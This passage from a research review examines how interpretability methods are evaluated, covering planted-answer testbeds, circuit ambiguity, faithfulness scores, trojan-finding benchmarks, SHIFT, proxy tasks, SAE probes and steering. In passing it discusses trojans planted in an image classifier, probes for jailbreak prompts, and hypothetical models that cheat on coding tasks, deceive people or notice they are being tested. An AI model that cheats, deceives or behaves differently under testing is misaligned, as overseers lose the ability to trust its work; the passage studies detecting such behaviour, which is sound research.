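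The reply seems right, but it doesn't make a testbed score as trustworthy as an ordinary benchmark score. A model that passes more programming tests has written more working programs, which is close to what its users want. A method that scores higher on InterpBench has become better at analysing InterpBench networks, but nobody wants it for that purpose, so researchers can't rely on simply tuning a method to raise its score.

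Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, tried to combine realism with a known algorithm by starting from an ordinary language model, GPT-2 large. They compiled three algorithms with Tracr. For each, they trained the model so that a linear map of its activations would match the compiled network's activations layer by layer. They also penalised wrong answers and any change in how the model handled ordinary text. To make the model rely on the planted variables, they swapped the part of its activations outside the planted subspace with the same part from another example.

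The model reached 99.9% accuracy at checking whether brackets balance, 99.2% at counting the letter "x" and 95.0% at addition, and its predictions on ordinary text hardly changed. Adding noise to the planted subspace did much more damage than adding it in random directions, so the model used that subspace.

Results on unfamiliar inputs were mixed. The bracket-checking model stayed between 97% and 99% accurate on three kinds of new example, compared with 75% to 89% for a model trained on the task without the algorithm. But the counting model got 2.8% right on strings three times as long, and the addition model got 0.9% right on four-digit sums. The compiled programs couldn't handle some of these tests either. Even so, Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model does not represent the planted variables on inputs very different from its training data.

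An answer key for such a model would be correct only near that data. It could still be good enough to score methods there, but Vergara-Browne and Soto leave that question to future work.

### Why failing counts for more than passing

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from a processor to a brain, but they don't think neuroscientists can dismiss their methods' failure on the chip just because chips and brains differ. They ask how anyone could expect a method that can't cope with a simple processor to work on a brain. Gupta and colleagues use the same reasoning when they treat InterpBench as a worst case.

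Some made-up numbers show why a failure can be so informative. Suppose that half of all proposed methods would work on real models. An easy testbed passes 95% of the methods that would work, but also 60% of those that wouldn't. If a method passes, the probability that it would work on real models is

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 61%

which is only a modest rise from 50%. If it fails, the probability falls to 0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.40), or about 11%.

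The low figure is right only if good methods almost always pass. They may not if they rely on something that ordinary training produces but the testbed lacks. If the methods that work on real models also passed only 60% of the time, failing would not be evidence that a method doesn't work on real models.

Plain attribution patching may be a real example, since the small gradients in InterpBench's networks could explain its poor result there. It looks much better on ordinary language models. Mueller and colleagues tested it on indirect object identification, and its circuits had a distance of 0.03 from the full model on GPT-2 small and 0.01 on Llama-3.1, the same as integrated gradients over inputs. On Qwen-2.5 it did clearly worse than integrated gradients, with a distance of 0.15 compared with 0.02.

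A faithful circuit need not be the true one, so these scores don't directly contradict the InterpBench result. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by applying one measure to both kinds of model. They ran plain attribution patching on ten InterpBench networks and on four tasks in ordinarily trained language models, each time extracting a circuit of the same size as the known or previously published one. They then measured how often the circuit gave the full model's answer on new prompts or, for one task, a valid answer.

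Plain attribution patching had its two worst failures on InterpBench networks, where researchers had planted the answer. Its circuits averaged only 26% on one network and 59% on another, while circuits from integrated gradients reached 100% on both. On the ordinary models, plain attribution patching always averaged within nine points of the published circuit. Someone who treated the InterpBench networks as a worst case would have been too pessimistic about the method.

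This doesn't excuse every failure. Jonas and Kording point out that brains also consist of many modules and have oscillations that may act as clock signals, so it isn't obvious which difference between a brain and a chip would make the methods work on brains. Anyone defending a method should name the structure that the testbed lacks and, ideally, show that the method works on a testbed that includes it.

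### What counts as the correct answer?

To write an answer key, people also need to know what they are looking for. This is easy in Rumbelow's addition example, where everyone agrees what each input contributes. It is also manageable for a network trained on modular addition, such as 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Researchers can describe such a network in terms of Fourier components, which are mathematically exact waves of different frequencies.

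Much of what people hope to find in language models has no precise definition. Suppose a method is meant to detect an inner optimiser, a process inside the model that searches for ways to achieve some goal. To test the method, someone has to build one network that definitely contains an inner optimiser and another that definitely doesn't, which they can't do without first defining the term precisely. The same problem applies even to a representation of a car. People can easily overlook this problem when working with toy systems, because they build those systems from things they have already defined.

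Even with exact definitions, there may be more than one right answer. Méloux and colleagues studied this in one of their small logical networks, which has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR (1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1). They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that gave perfect answers with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

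They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tried only two algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, with a total of 159 possible locations.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one. More encouragingly, networks trained to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. Language models do many things, so they might be less ambiguous than the toy networks suggest. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are very unlike language models, but they think anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear at scale should have to demonstrate it.

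More recent evidence suggests that different circuits can still do the same job in real language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Every circuit was for copying a sequence, so that "A B C D … A B C" continues with "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the models' training text. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but each worked well on the other's tokens. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Repeated runs on tokens of similar frequency also gave different circuits that did the same job.

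To check that their tests were strong enough to notice real differences, they trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. Their procedure detected the difference. This supports the negative result on ordinary models because it shows that the procedure can find a difference when there is one, but it still assumes that differences in the larger models would be about as easy to detect.

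Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied groups of 12 neurons in three other language models. The models answered questions that took two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to the villain, Scar. When Yavuz copied in the 12 neurons' activations from a question about the film's main character, the model usually changed its answer from Scar to Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

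Across the three models, the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of them, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This was much more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was low (13 of 15 cases) than when it was high (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. Perhaps computations in real models are less ambiguous when they produce a confident answer.

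Alternative circuits are also not always interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that different but equally defensible analyses produced circuits that functioned differently.

Méloux and colleagues note that the existence of several equally correct circuits may not matter to someone who just wants to predict or control a model. Physicists work with both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. But it does matter for scoring methods on a testbed. If the answer key lists only one of the correct circuits, a method that finds another will lose points.

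InterpBench's strictness loss should reduce this risk, since it stops spare components from influencing the answer. Yet on one InterpBench network, Geng and colleagues used integrated gradients to find 30 different circuits that were the same size as the known one and matched the model's answers 100% of the time on average. The circuits may differ only in unimportant edges, but an edge-by-edge comparison with the known circuit would still count those differences as errors.

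Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend that researchers say which explanations their evidence cannot distinguish. They call a set of such explanations an equivalence class, and its size depends on what researchers can do to the model. Similarly, two iron filings may look and weigh the same though one is magnetised, and only someone with a magnet can tell them apart.

Success on a testbed may not carry over to real data that lacks the same variation. Suppose the testbed's designers can change a text's sentiment without changing its topic. A method might separate the two features there but fail on a collection of real texts in which sentiment and topic always change together, because the method needs them to vary separately.

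### Can faithfulness scores fill the gap?

Real models have no known ground truth, so researchers usually fall back on faithfulness scores, which they compute by replacing the signals outside a circuit. Geng and colleagues asked whether such a score at least ranks circuits correctly.

They compared pairs of circuits of equal size. The score *F* measured how close a circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's on one set of prompts. A second measure, *Q*, was how often its answers matched the model's on new prompts. If *B* is the circuit with the better behaviour and *W* the worse one, the score misranks the pair when

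*Q*(*B*) > *Q*(*W*) but *F*(*W*) > *F*(*B*)

They first edited known or published circuits by hand, swapping anywhere from one component to 75% of the components for others. When they replaced the outside signals with activations from other prompts, the score misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits on the four language-model tasks and 0.7% to 16.3% on the InterpBench networks. They then compared circuits found by four automatic methods. On the language-model tasks, the score misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

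Most of these mistakes were small. For the automatically discovered circuits, the higher-scoring circuit in a misranked pair matched the model's answers about one or two percentage points less often than the lower-scoring one. With 100 prompts per task, that is a difference of about one or two prompts, so many of the pairs were nearly tied.

Other replacements led to much worse mistakes. When Geng and colleagues replaced the outside signals with zeros on one InterpBench network, the score ranked edited circuits above the true circuit in 72% of comparisons. In those cases, the edited circuits matched the model's answers 61 points less often on average than the true circuit did. Only a testbed could expose this failure so clearly, because nobody would have known the true circuit in an ordinary model.

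They attribute the misrankings to what they call "context distortion". A component inside the circuit normally receives signals from many others, including some outside the circuit. Suppose an attention head is processing a sentence about Mary, and the evaluator replaces half of its incoming signals with ones from a sentence about Tom. The head still computes as usual, but on a mixture it would never receive in the intact model. A circuit that happens to work well on such mixtures can score higher than one that better reproduces the model's behaviour.

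To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the behavioural gap was at least half a point and the wrong ranking persisted on new prompts. They then restored some of the original outside signals without changing the circuits. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one restoration made the score rank the better circuit higher, and the correction also held on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring signals to about 5% of the eligible components was enough.

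That is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the problem, though 96 is a generous count because each pair got up to 50 attempts and a restored signal may supply information that the circuit could not have computed. *Q* is also imperfect. It too replaces outside signals with ones from other prompts, which can cause some of the same distortion, and a circuit can give the right answers without being the mechanism the model uses.

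The choice of replacement can even change whether a group of neurons seems to matter. In a separate experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a model answered questions about capital cities, and its margin in favour of the correct answer fell by 27%. Replacing the same neurons' activations with those from other capital-city questions made almost no difference. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so although the model relied on them, there was no sign that they carried information specific to Paris.

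Geng and colleagues' results also allow a rough check of the transfer argument. With replacement signals from other prompts, the faithfulness score misranked 8.7% of pairs of automatically discovered circuits in InterpBench and 18.0% of pairs on the language-model tasks. Anyone who relied on the InterpBench figure would have expected about half as many mistakes as the score made there. The two sets differ in their tasks and candidate circuits as well as in how the models were trained, so the gap can't all be attributed to a lack of realism.

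## What makes a practical task a fair test of an interpretability method?

Researchers who test a method on a practical task, using a model they care about, don't have to assume that results from a testbed will hold for that model. But they have to choose the task and the baselines, and a bad choice of either can make a useless method look good.

### The demand for useful results

In February 2023, Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, began publishing *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, twelve posts about the gap between interpretability research and what engineers could use. Many of his criticisms were of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer networks. Casper thought its researchers picked favourable examples, relied too much on slow work by human experts, and rarely did anything useful with their results.

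They also spent much of their time on toy problems. Casper objected that toy problems leave out the hardest part of the job, coming up with a good hypothesis. People know how to add, so they can guess how a small network might do it. Guessing is much harder with a large language model, because nobody could write a program by hand that does what it does.

Casper considered intuition an inadequate way to judge an explanation, and weak or improvised tests not much better. A method should instead help people do something an engineer would value:

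- predict how a model will handle interesting new inputs,
- guide edits that change what a model does, or
- replace a model that does a non-trivial task with a simpler, reverse-engineered program.

This didn't have to mean record-breaking systems. Fairly simple debugging would count.

Casper also wanted people to hold every technique to the same standard, whether or not anyone calls it interpretability. In one post, Casper listed useful results from other kinds of research and asked readers how excited they would be if researchers studying circuits had achieved them instead. Readers who would be more impressed are holding interpretability to a lower standard.

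Tests with known answers were still an option. Casper challenged researchers to take two small networks and recover the program that had labelled the data. Casper admitted that these were still toy problems, but the people solving them had not chosen the problems themselves.

### Planted trojans

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, and the researchers tested whether interpretability methods could help people find the triggers. Finding out why a model fails is a practical goal, and the researchers knew the right answers because they had planted the trojans.

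They planted the trojans by altering or relabelling a small share of the training images. Four triggers were patches pasted into the image, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog". Another four changed the style of the whole image, such as an elephant-skin texture that made it answer "ice cream". The last four were ordinary objects in the photograph, such as a fork, which made it answer "cicada". The patches and styles worked on 82% to 100% of new images, and the objects on 31% to 43%. Accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary test set would not reveal a trojan unless it contained the trigger.

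Casper and colleagues first tested 16 saliency methods. They made the task easier by supplying images that already contained a patch, which someone debugging a real model wouldn't have, and measured how well each saliency map matched the patch's location. Most methods did little or no better than an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues had compared saliency maps to edge detection mainly by eye, but Casper and colleagues scored the edge detector on the same measure as the saliency methods.

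The group then tested nine methods that need no images of the trigger. These methods generate or assemble pictures that push the network towards the suspicious answer, in the hope that the pictures will resemble the trigger. For each method, 100 people used its pictures to try to pick each trigger from eight options. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, and no method raised overall accuracy above 50%. None helped much with the style trojans. A further 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods together and did best, though not by a statistically significant margin.

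Pictures designed to activate the network's internal neurons were less useful than pictures designed to activate the output for the wrong answer. The most successful methods came from research on adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to fool a network. Casper would not have objected to their origin, because he thought the label "interpretability" was of little use to an engineer.

Casper and colleagues were cautious about what a failure on their benchmark means. The benchmark had only 12 trojans, and the results may depend on the design of the survey. Someone who picks "fork" from a list might never have thought of a fork without seeing the list. On the other hand, networks tend to learn trojans very strongly, which could make trojans easier to find than real bugs.

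### Why winning is evidence

Casper wanted practical tasks because he saw usefulness as largely the point of the research. In 2025, Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued for them on the grounds that usefulness is also evidence that a finding is real.

Marks worries that interpretability findings may be illusory, as some saliency maps were, or true but unimportant. Researchers can guard against illusory findings with checks such as randomising a network's weights, but they tend to invent such checks after a new kind of claim has already misled people. To illustrate a true finding with no obvious use, Marks imagines someone discovering that a numerical quirk makes GPT-2's internal vector for the phrase "tough luck" 1.00001 times as large as it should be.

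A finding can also be of some use but far too little for its purpose. Some neuroscientists have hoped that their field would lead to a strong truth serum, but as far as Marks knows, nothing it has inspired works better than alcohol. Marks claims no expertise in neuroscience and offers this only as a parable. An outsider can't easily tell whether such a field needs a few more insights or is still far from its goal.

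Marks proposes showing that a method beats baselines on a downstream task. If the task is to make a model more honest, for instance, researchers should compare the method with telling the model to be honest, showing it examples of honesty in the prompt, and fine-tuning it on those examples. Marks thinks the insights from a method that beats these baselines are less likely to be illusory or unimportant.

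That conclusion assumes that an illusory insight will fail when someone tries to use it. It often will, but a false claim can happen to correlate with something useful, as the supposed sarcasm direction did in the imaginary film reviews. A win is therefore better evidence that the method does something useful than that people have correctly explained why it works.

Marks also assumes that an insight is probably important if it solves a problem nobody else can solve. This assumption is weakest when researchers choose the problem to suit the method. They could find a narrow, unusual task on which their method happens to win, and that would be little evidence of how it performs on other tasks.

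Finally, the method has to beat the best existing baseline, which its inventors may not know about. Nobody can list every possible baseline, so any win is provisional. The example below shows how Marks learned this from experience.

Marks imagines Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, explaining that work to the head of AT&T, and favours the answer that it solves problems nobody else can, even toy ones. A first application seems a better sign of future usefulness than elegance, since many elegant pieces of mathematics have no known use. One could object that science doesn't need to justify itself this way. Information theory turned out to be useful far beyond its first applications, and perhaps its elegance was the best sign that it would be. After several applications, people may also learn less from one more than from the theory's elegance.

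### How much may the competitors do?

Marks distinguishes three grades of demonstration. In a "fair fight", competitors have the same data and the same access to the model. In a "no holds barred" demonstration, they may also use any other way of solving the problem, including collecting new data. A demonstration "in the wild" addresses a problem that people actually face.

Marks asks only for fair fights and accepts toy tasks, because a fair fight provides most of the evidence that an insight is real. The stricter grades also depend on whether the problem is likely to come up. Marks thinks people can partly settle that by reasoning about the problems they expect, without waiting for a demonstration.

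Whoever designs a practical task also chooses its rules, and a rule against collecting more data can let an interpretability method win by excluding the obvious solution. The rule is more convincing if it reflects a real obstacle to collecting data, and *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* (Marks, 2025) describes some cases where it would.

Suppose all the X-rays that show pneumonia come from one hospital, and all those that don't come from another. A classifier trained on them may learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Better data would fix this, but getting it might mean moving sick patients from one hospital to the other. Or suppose a model cheats on a programming task in a way too subtle for reviewers to notice. They can't train it to stop if they can't tell when it cheats, but the model's internals might represent the fact that it is cheating.

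By contrast, Marks expects interpretability to lose to ordinary training when people can easily produce and recognise the bad behaviour. If a chatbot flatters its users, developers can collect examples and train it to stop. A steering method would have to beat that training, which machine learning already does well.

### SHIFT

The best-known attempt at a fair test has the same structure as the X-ray problem. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on short professional biographies to distinguish nurses from professors. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could get every training example right by learning gender alone.

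The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, averaged over all the tokens in a biography. It got the profession right only 61.9% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Its answers matched gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned to predict gender instead of profession.

Their technique, SHIFT, tries to repair the classifier without any biographies of male nurses or female professors. It has four steps:

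1. Estimate how much each SAE latent matters to the classifier. For a latent *a* and a biography *x*, the effect is *m*(*x*, with *a* set to 0) − *m*(*x*), where *m* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A positive effect means that the classifier becomes less confident in the right answer without the latent.
2. Have a person look at each important latent and judge whether it is relevant to profession. The person sees texts that activate the latent and the words whose probabilities it affects most.
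3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those latents still at zero.

The team judged 55 of the 67 important latents irrelevant to the task. One of the 55 was active on female-related words in women's biographies and made the model more likely to produce words such as "husband" and "née". The team kept a latent that responded to "nurse" and "RN".

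The table gives the results on the balanced set. If a classifier ignores gender, its predictions should match gender about 50% of the time. The last column gives the classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
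| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The baseline was the concept bottleneck, which compares each biography with 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and gives the classifier only the 20 similarity scores. Marks and colleagues chose it because most techniques for removing an unwanted cue need some data in which the cue does not match the correct answer, and the rules of the task excluded such data.

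They also tried replacing latents with individual neurons, but people couldn't interpret the neurons well enough to choose among them. Even when the team gave this version an unfair advantage by using the balanced data to choose 55 neurons, it reached only 75.5%.

The team later repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, and the result was less one-sided. SHIFT without retraining classified 76.0% of professions correctly, compared with 90.2% for the concept bottleneck. Retraining raised SHIFT's accuracy to 95.0%.

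With retraining, SHIFT beat its baseline on both models and came close to a classifier trained on balanced data. Judged as a fair comparison, this looked like a clear success.

### The baseline nobody had tried

A much simpler method did the same job. Tim Hua (2025), in *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, deleted pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the biographies and then trained an ordinary classifier on the biased data. The classifier got 93.7% of professions right on the balanced set and 89.2% in its worst group, compared with 93.1% and 89.0% for SHIFT with retraining.

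However, Hua's classifier read the activations at layer 1 of Pythia-70M, while Marks and colleagues had used layer 4, where deleting the words gave only 86.5%. Choosing an earlier layer is allowed as long as nobody uses results on the balanced set to choose it, but Hua's post doesn't explain the choice. Hua also got 92.7% with another model by training directly on its embeddings, which are its representations of words before the first layer, so the good result doesn't seem specific to one layer.

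Hua also examined how SHIFT worked. Of the 55 latents that Marks and colleagues removed, 10 came from an SAE trained on the embeddings. A word's embedding doesn't depend on the words around it, so these latents can do little more than detect particular words. Removing just those 10 gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave 84%, but accuracy on the worst group fell to 58.5%. Much of SHIFT's success therefore came from latents that worked roughly like a list of gendered words.

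Marks accepted the criticism and now worries that SHIFT may be an elaborate way of deleting words, just as saliency maps can be an elaborate way of detecting edges. Removing that worry would require a task on which SHIFT succeeds and word deletion fails. Hua concludes only that these biographies are too easy a test, not that SHIFT is a bad method. The distinction matters because other researchers have since turned SHIFT into a benchmark score for SAEs.

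One possible advantage of SHIFT is that a person reading through latents might discover a cue nobody had suspected, whereas deleting gendered words requires knowing that gender is the problem. Marks and colleagues didn't test this, because they built the dataset around gender and already knew the cue. A better test would hide the cue from the people using each method.

The episode suggests that researchers can find baselines by asking what simple procedure could produce the same result if the sophisticated explanation were wrong. For saliency maps that procedure was edge detection, and for SHIFT it was deleting words. The concept bottleneck was a reasonable competitor, but it was a less revealing comparison because it also worked with a model's representations of concepts. Once researchers have identified a simple procedure, they can look for a task where it ought to fail.

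Shan and Mueller (2025) may have found a fair test. They removed selected SAE latents from Gemma-2-9B and reduced its stereotypes about race, gender and profession without making it worse at recognising the demographic group that a name suggests. Deleting the names would also have reduced the stereotypes, but it would have made this recognition impossible. One technique for choosing latents worked for stereotypes about professions, while another worked better for education. An instruction to ignore stereotypes would be another natural baseline for this task, because it leaves the names in place.

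The rules also have to account for everything a method uses. SHIFT's SAEs learned from about 2 billion tokens of the Pile, a large general text collection, and people interpreted their latents by looking at text from it. Marks and colleagues stress that they used no extra labelled data. But the Pile presumably mentions some male nurses, and a competitor with the same resources could search for those passages. It's debatable whether that would break the rule against collecting new data, so there is good reason to write the rules down before the contest starts.

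### Linking the task to a larger goal

A method may win a fair comparison on a task that doesn't matter. Hua points out that researchers have practised separating gender from profession, or a review's sentiment from the type of product, while the pairs that matter for safety are more like "doing what people want" and "doing what looks good to people". Success with the first kind of pair may be very weak evidence of success with the second.

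Google DeepMind's interpretability team uses what it calls proxy tasks. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda defines them as objective tasks that researchers can attempt today and that track a larger goal they can't yet test. The objective result helps show that an insight is true, and the link to the larger goal is a reason to think it is useful. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from noticing when people are testing them, a suitable proxy is to stop a current model from noticing and check whether its behaviour changes.

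Nanda's team suggests judging a proxy task by imagining that the project succeeds at it. If success wouldn't make the researchers more confident that they were closer to the larger goal, they need another task. The team thinks its own earlier work on SAEs failed this test. For much of 2024 it tried to reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active latents. The reconstructions improved, but nobody knew how accurate they had to be to be useful, and Nanda doesn't think the team learned much in the first half of that year.

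A proxy can also be useful at first and later mislead researchers. Suppose they want to catch models that deceive people, and their proxy is detecting lies in a set of transcripts. If the lying models in those transcripts tend to think "I should lie now", a detector could score very well by looking for that thought, but it would miss a model that deceives people without spelling out its intentions. Nanda's team therefore recommends trying the method on different data and regularly asking how it could succeed on the proxy without achieving the goal.

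A related worry is that researchers will stop asking whether they have learned anything. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post critical of the approach, distinguishes understanding a model from improving a chosen measure of its behaviour, since a method can do either without the other. The post warns that a field which tries to track both will end up tracking only the measure, because it is much easier to see.

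Nanda's team accepts a testable prediction as a proxy task, so proxy tasks leave some room for understanding. Casper's list of engineering tests also began with predictions. Researchers who think they know why a model behaves as it does can work out what it should do in a new situation and then check. As with Marks's argument, the hope is that a false explanation will eventually lead to a wrong prediction. The explanation also has to be relevant to the larger goal, or a correct prediction will show only that the researchers understand something unimportant.

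But some predictions can't be compared with those of simpler methods. When Lindsey and colleagues predicted that Claude 3.5 Haiku would answer "Sacramento", they were predicting the effect of changing its internal features, so someone without access to those features couldn't have made the same prediction. By contrast, someone who has only read a model's past answers can try to predict how it will respond to a new prompt. If they make the same prediction without the interpretability method, its success is no evidence that the method contributed anything.

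## How have interpretability methods fared on practical tasks?

By early 2025, interpretability researchers had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and several groups tested whether SAEs could do anything useful that simpler methods couldn't. On tasks where people knew in advance what they were looking for, SAEs mostly couldn't. SAEs and newer tools have done better when researchers were trying to find out what was going on inside a model, though many of those tests lacked a strong baseline.

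### Do sparse autoencoders make better probes?

An ordinary probe can use all of the thousands of numbers in a model's activations, so it may pick up accidental patterns if its training examples are scarce or mislabelled. A probe limited to a few SAE latents should be less likely to do this, provided the latents correspond to meaningful features.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a headline ran on the front page. They recorded Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text and trained five kinds of ordinary probe on them, from logistic regression to small neural networks. For the SAE probe, they converted the activations into latents and ranked each latent *i* by

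|mean of *z*ᵢ over the "yes" texts − mean of *z*ᵢ over the "no" texts|

They then trained a logistic regression on the top 16 or 128 latents.

With so many SAEs and settings available, some SAE probe was bound to perform best on some datasets by chance. The team therefore imagined a practitioner with a "quiver" of methods, who tries them all on validation data and uses the best one on the test data. SAE probes are useful if adding them to the quiver raises the test score. With up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

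SAE probes also didn't help in the harder conditions where they were expected to be most useful. The team cut the training set to as few as two examples and, in a separate test, made one of the two classes as rare as 5%. Adding SAE probes didn't improve the average result in either case. The team also flipped up to half of the training labels at random. They couldn't use mislabeled validation data to pick the best method, so they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average.

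Logistic regression also tended to do better when the test texts differed from the training texts. In one of the eight datasets used to test this, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and then in French translations. A single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French (random guessing gives 0.5). The team translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. An automatic labelling system had described this latent as detecting mentions of living rooms, which was consistent with the English examples.

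Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Their probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, not just its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the competing probes used only the last token. Once the team added a baseline that learned which tokens to use, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes this as a pattern in which promising SAE results disappeared when the team looked hard for a better baseline.

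In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results on a task closer to AI safety. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests, including ones with jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones asking only how many words a dangerous request contained. For the final test, they used prompts from other sources, jailbreaks that the probes had not seen, and new kinds of harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones asking for a dangerous request to be put in capital letters.

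An ordinary linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. About 20 latents together fit it, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected SAEs to do better. Further training the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

The SAEs did poorly partly because they lost relevant information. A linear probe scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts when it was trained on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. But that doesn't fully explain the result. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly with 20 latents. Or it may be such a combination, but the SAE failed to learn the right concepts. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell which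 explanation was right, and they became less sure that an ideal SAE would have won.

Kantamneni and colleagues have the same doubt, since even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. They suggest repeating the experiment on models trained to play board games, whose true features researchers know. If probes built from the true features also failed to beat logistic regression, the same failure by SAE probes would be poor evidence that the SAE had found the wrong features.

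Smith and colleagues nonetheless decided to give SAE research a lower priority. They say their own result alone would not have justified this, but other groups had also found SAEs disappointing for steering models and removing knowledge from them. They argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where SAEs outperform other methods.

### Steering against a plain instruction

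The steering result they were referring to came from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which compared ways of making a model include a given concept in its answers. For example, the model might have to mention the Golden Gate Bridge while responding to an unrelated instruction. *AxBench* used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, taken from a public list of labels for SAE latents.

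GPT-4o-mini judged each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept (*c*), whether it followed the instruction (*i*) and whether it was fluent (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

*S* = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

An answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 on the three measures gets 1.5 overall. A zero on any measure makes the overall score 0, so a method can't do well by making the model produce incoherent text about the concept. Stronger steering usually makes the model express the concept more and follow the instruction less, so the team chose each method's steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

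Wu and colleagues also tested whether each method could detect the concept in a text. The table gives averages over the four layers. It omits full fine-tuning, which they ran only on the smaller model, where it averaged 0.676.

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, which fine-tunes a few directions | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 | – |
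| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both jobs | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

Prompting the model for the concept worked best. Among the methods that add a direction to the activations, only Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, came close. Subtracting one average activation from another also beat SAEs on both tasks, and it needs only a small set of labelled examples.

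A classifier that only counted words, with no access to Gemma's activations, scored 0.914 on concept detection. A method can therefore score above 0.9 without finding anything about how the model represents the concept.

Being good at detecting a concept also did not make a method good at producing it. The linear probe was nearly the best detector but almost useless for steering. Choosing the SAE latent that best detected the concept raised the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. More than a year later, *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) notes that SAE features need not be useful for steering.

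Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the SAEs' poor results may come from bad labels. The automatic system behind the public list tends to describe latents in terms of particular words and to miss broader ideas. If someone steers with a mislabelled latent, the judge will find the labelled concept missing even though the latent had its usual effect.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up on this with better labels in *Steering LLMs?*. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They measured how often each latent was active in a post and matched the latent to the tag that this best predicted. They dropped rare tags and latents with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. Steering with these latents scored about as well on several sites as LoRA had in AxBench,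 but it still did worse than prompting.

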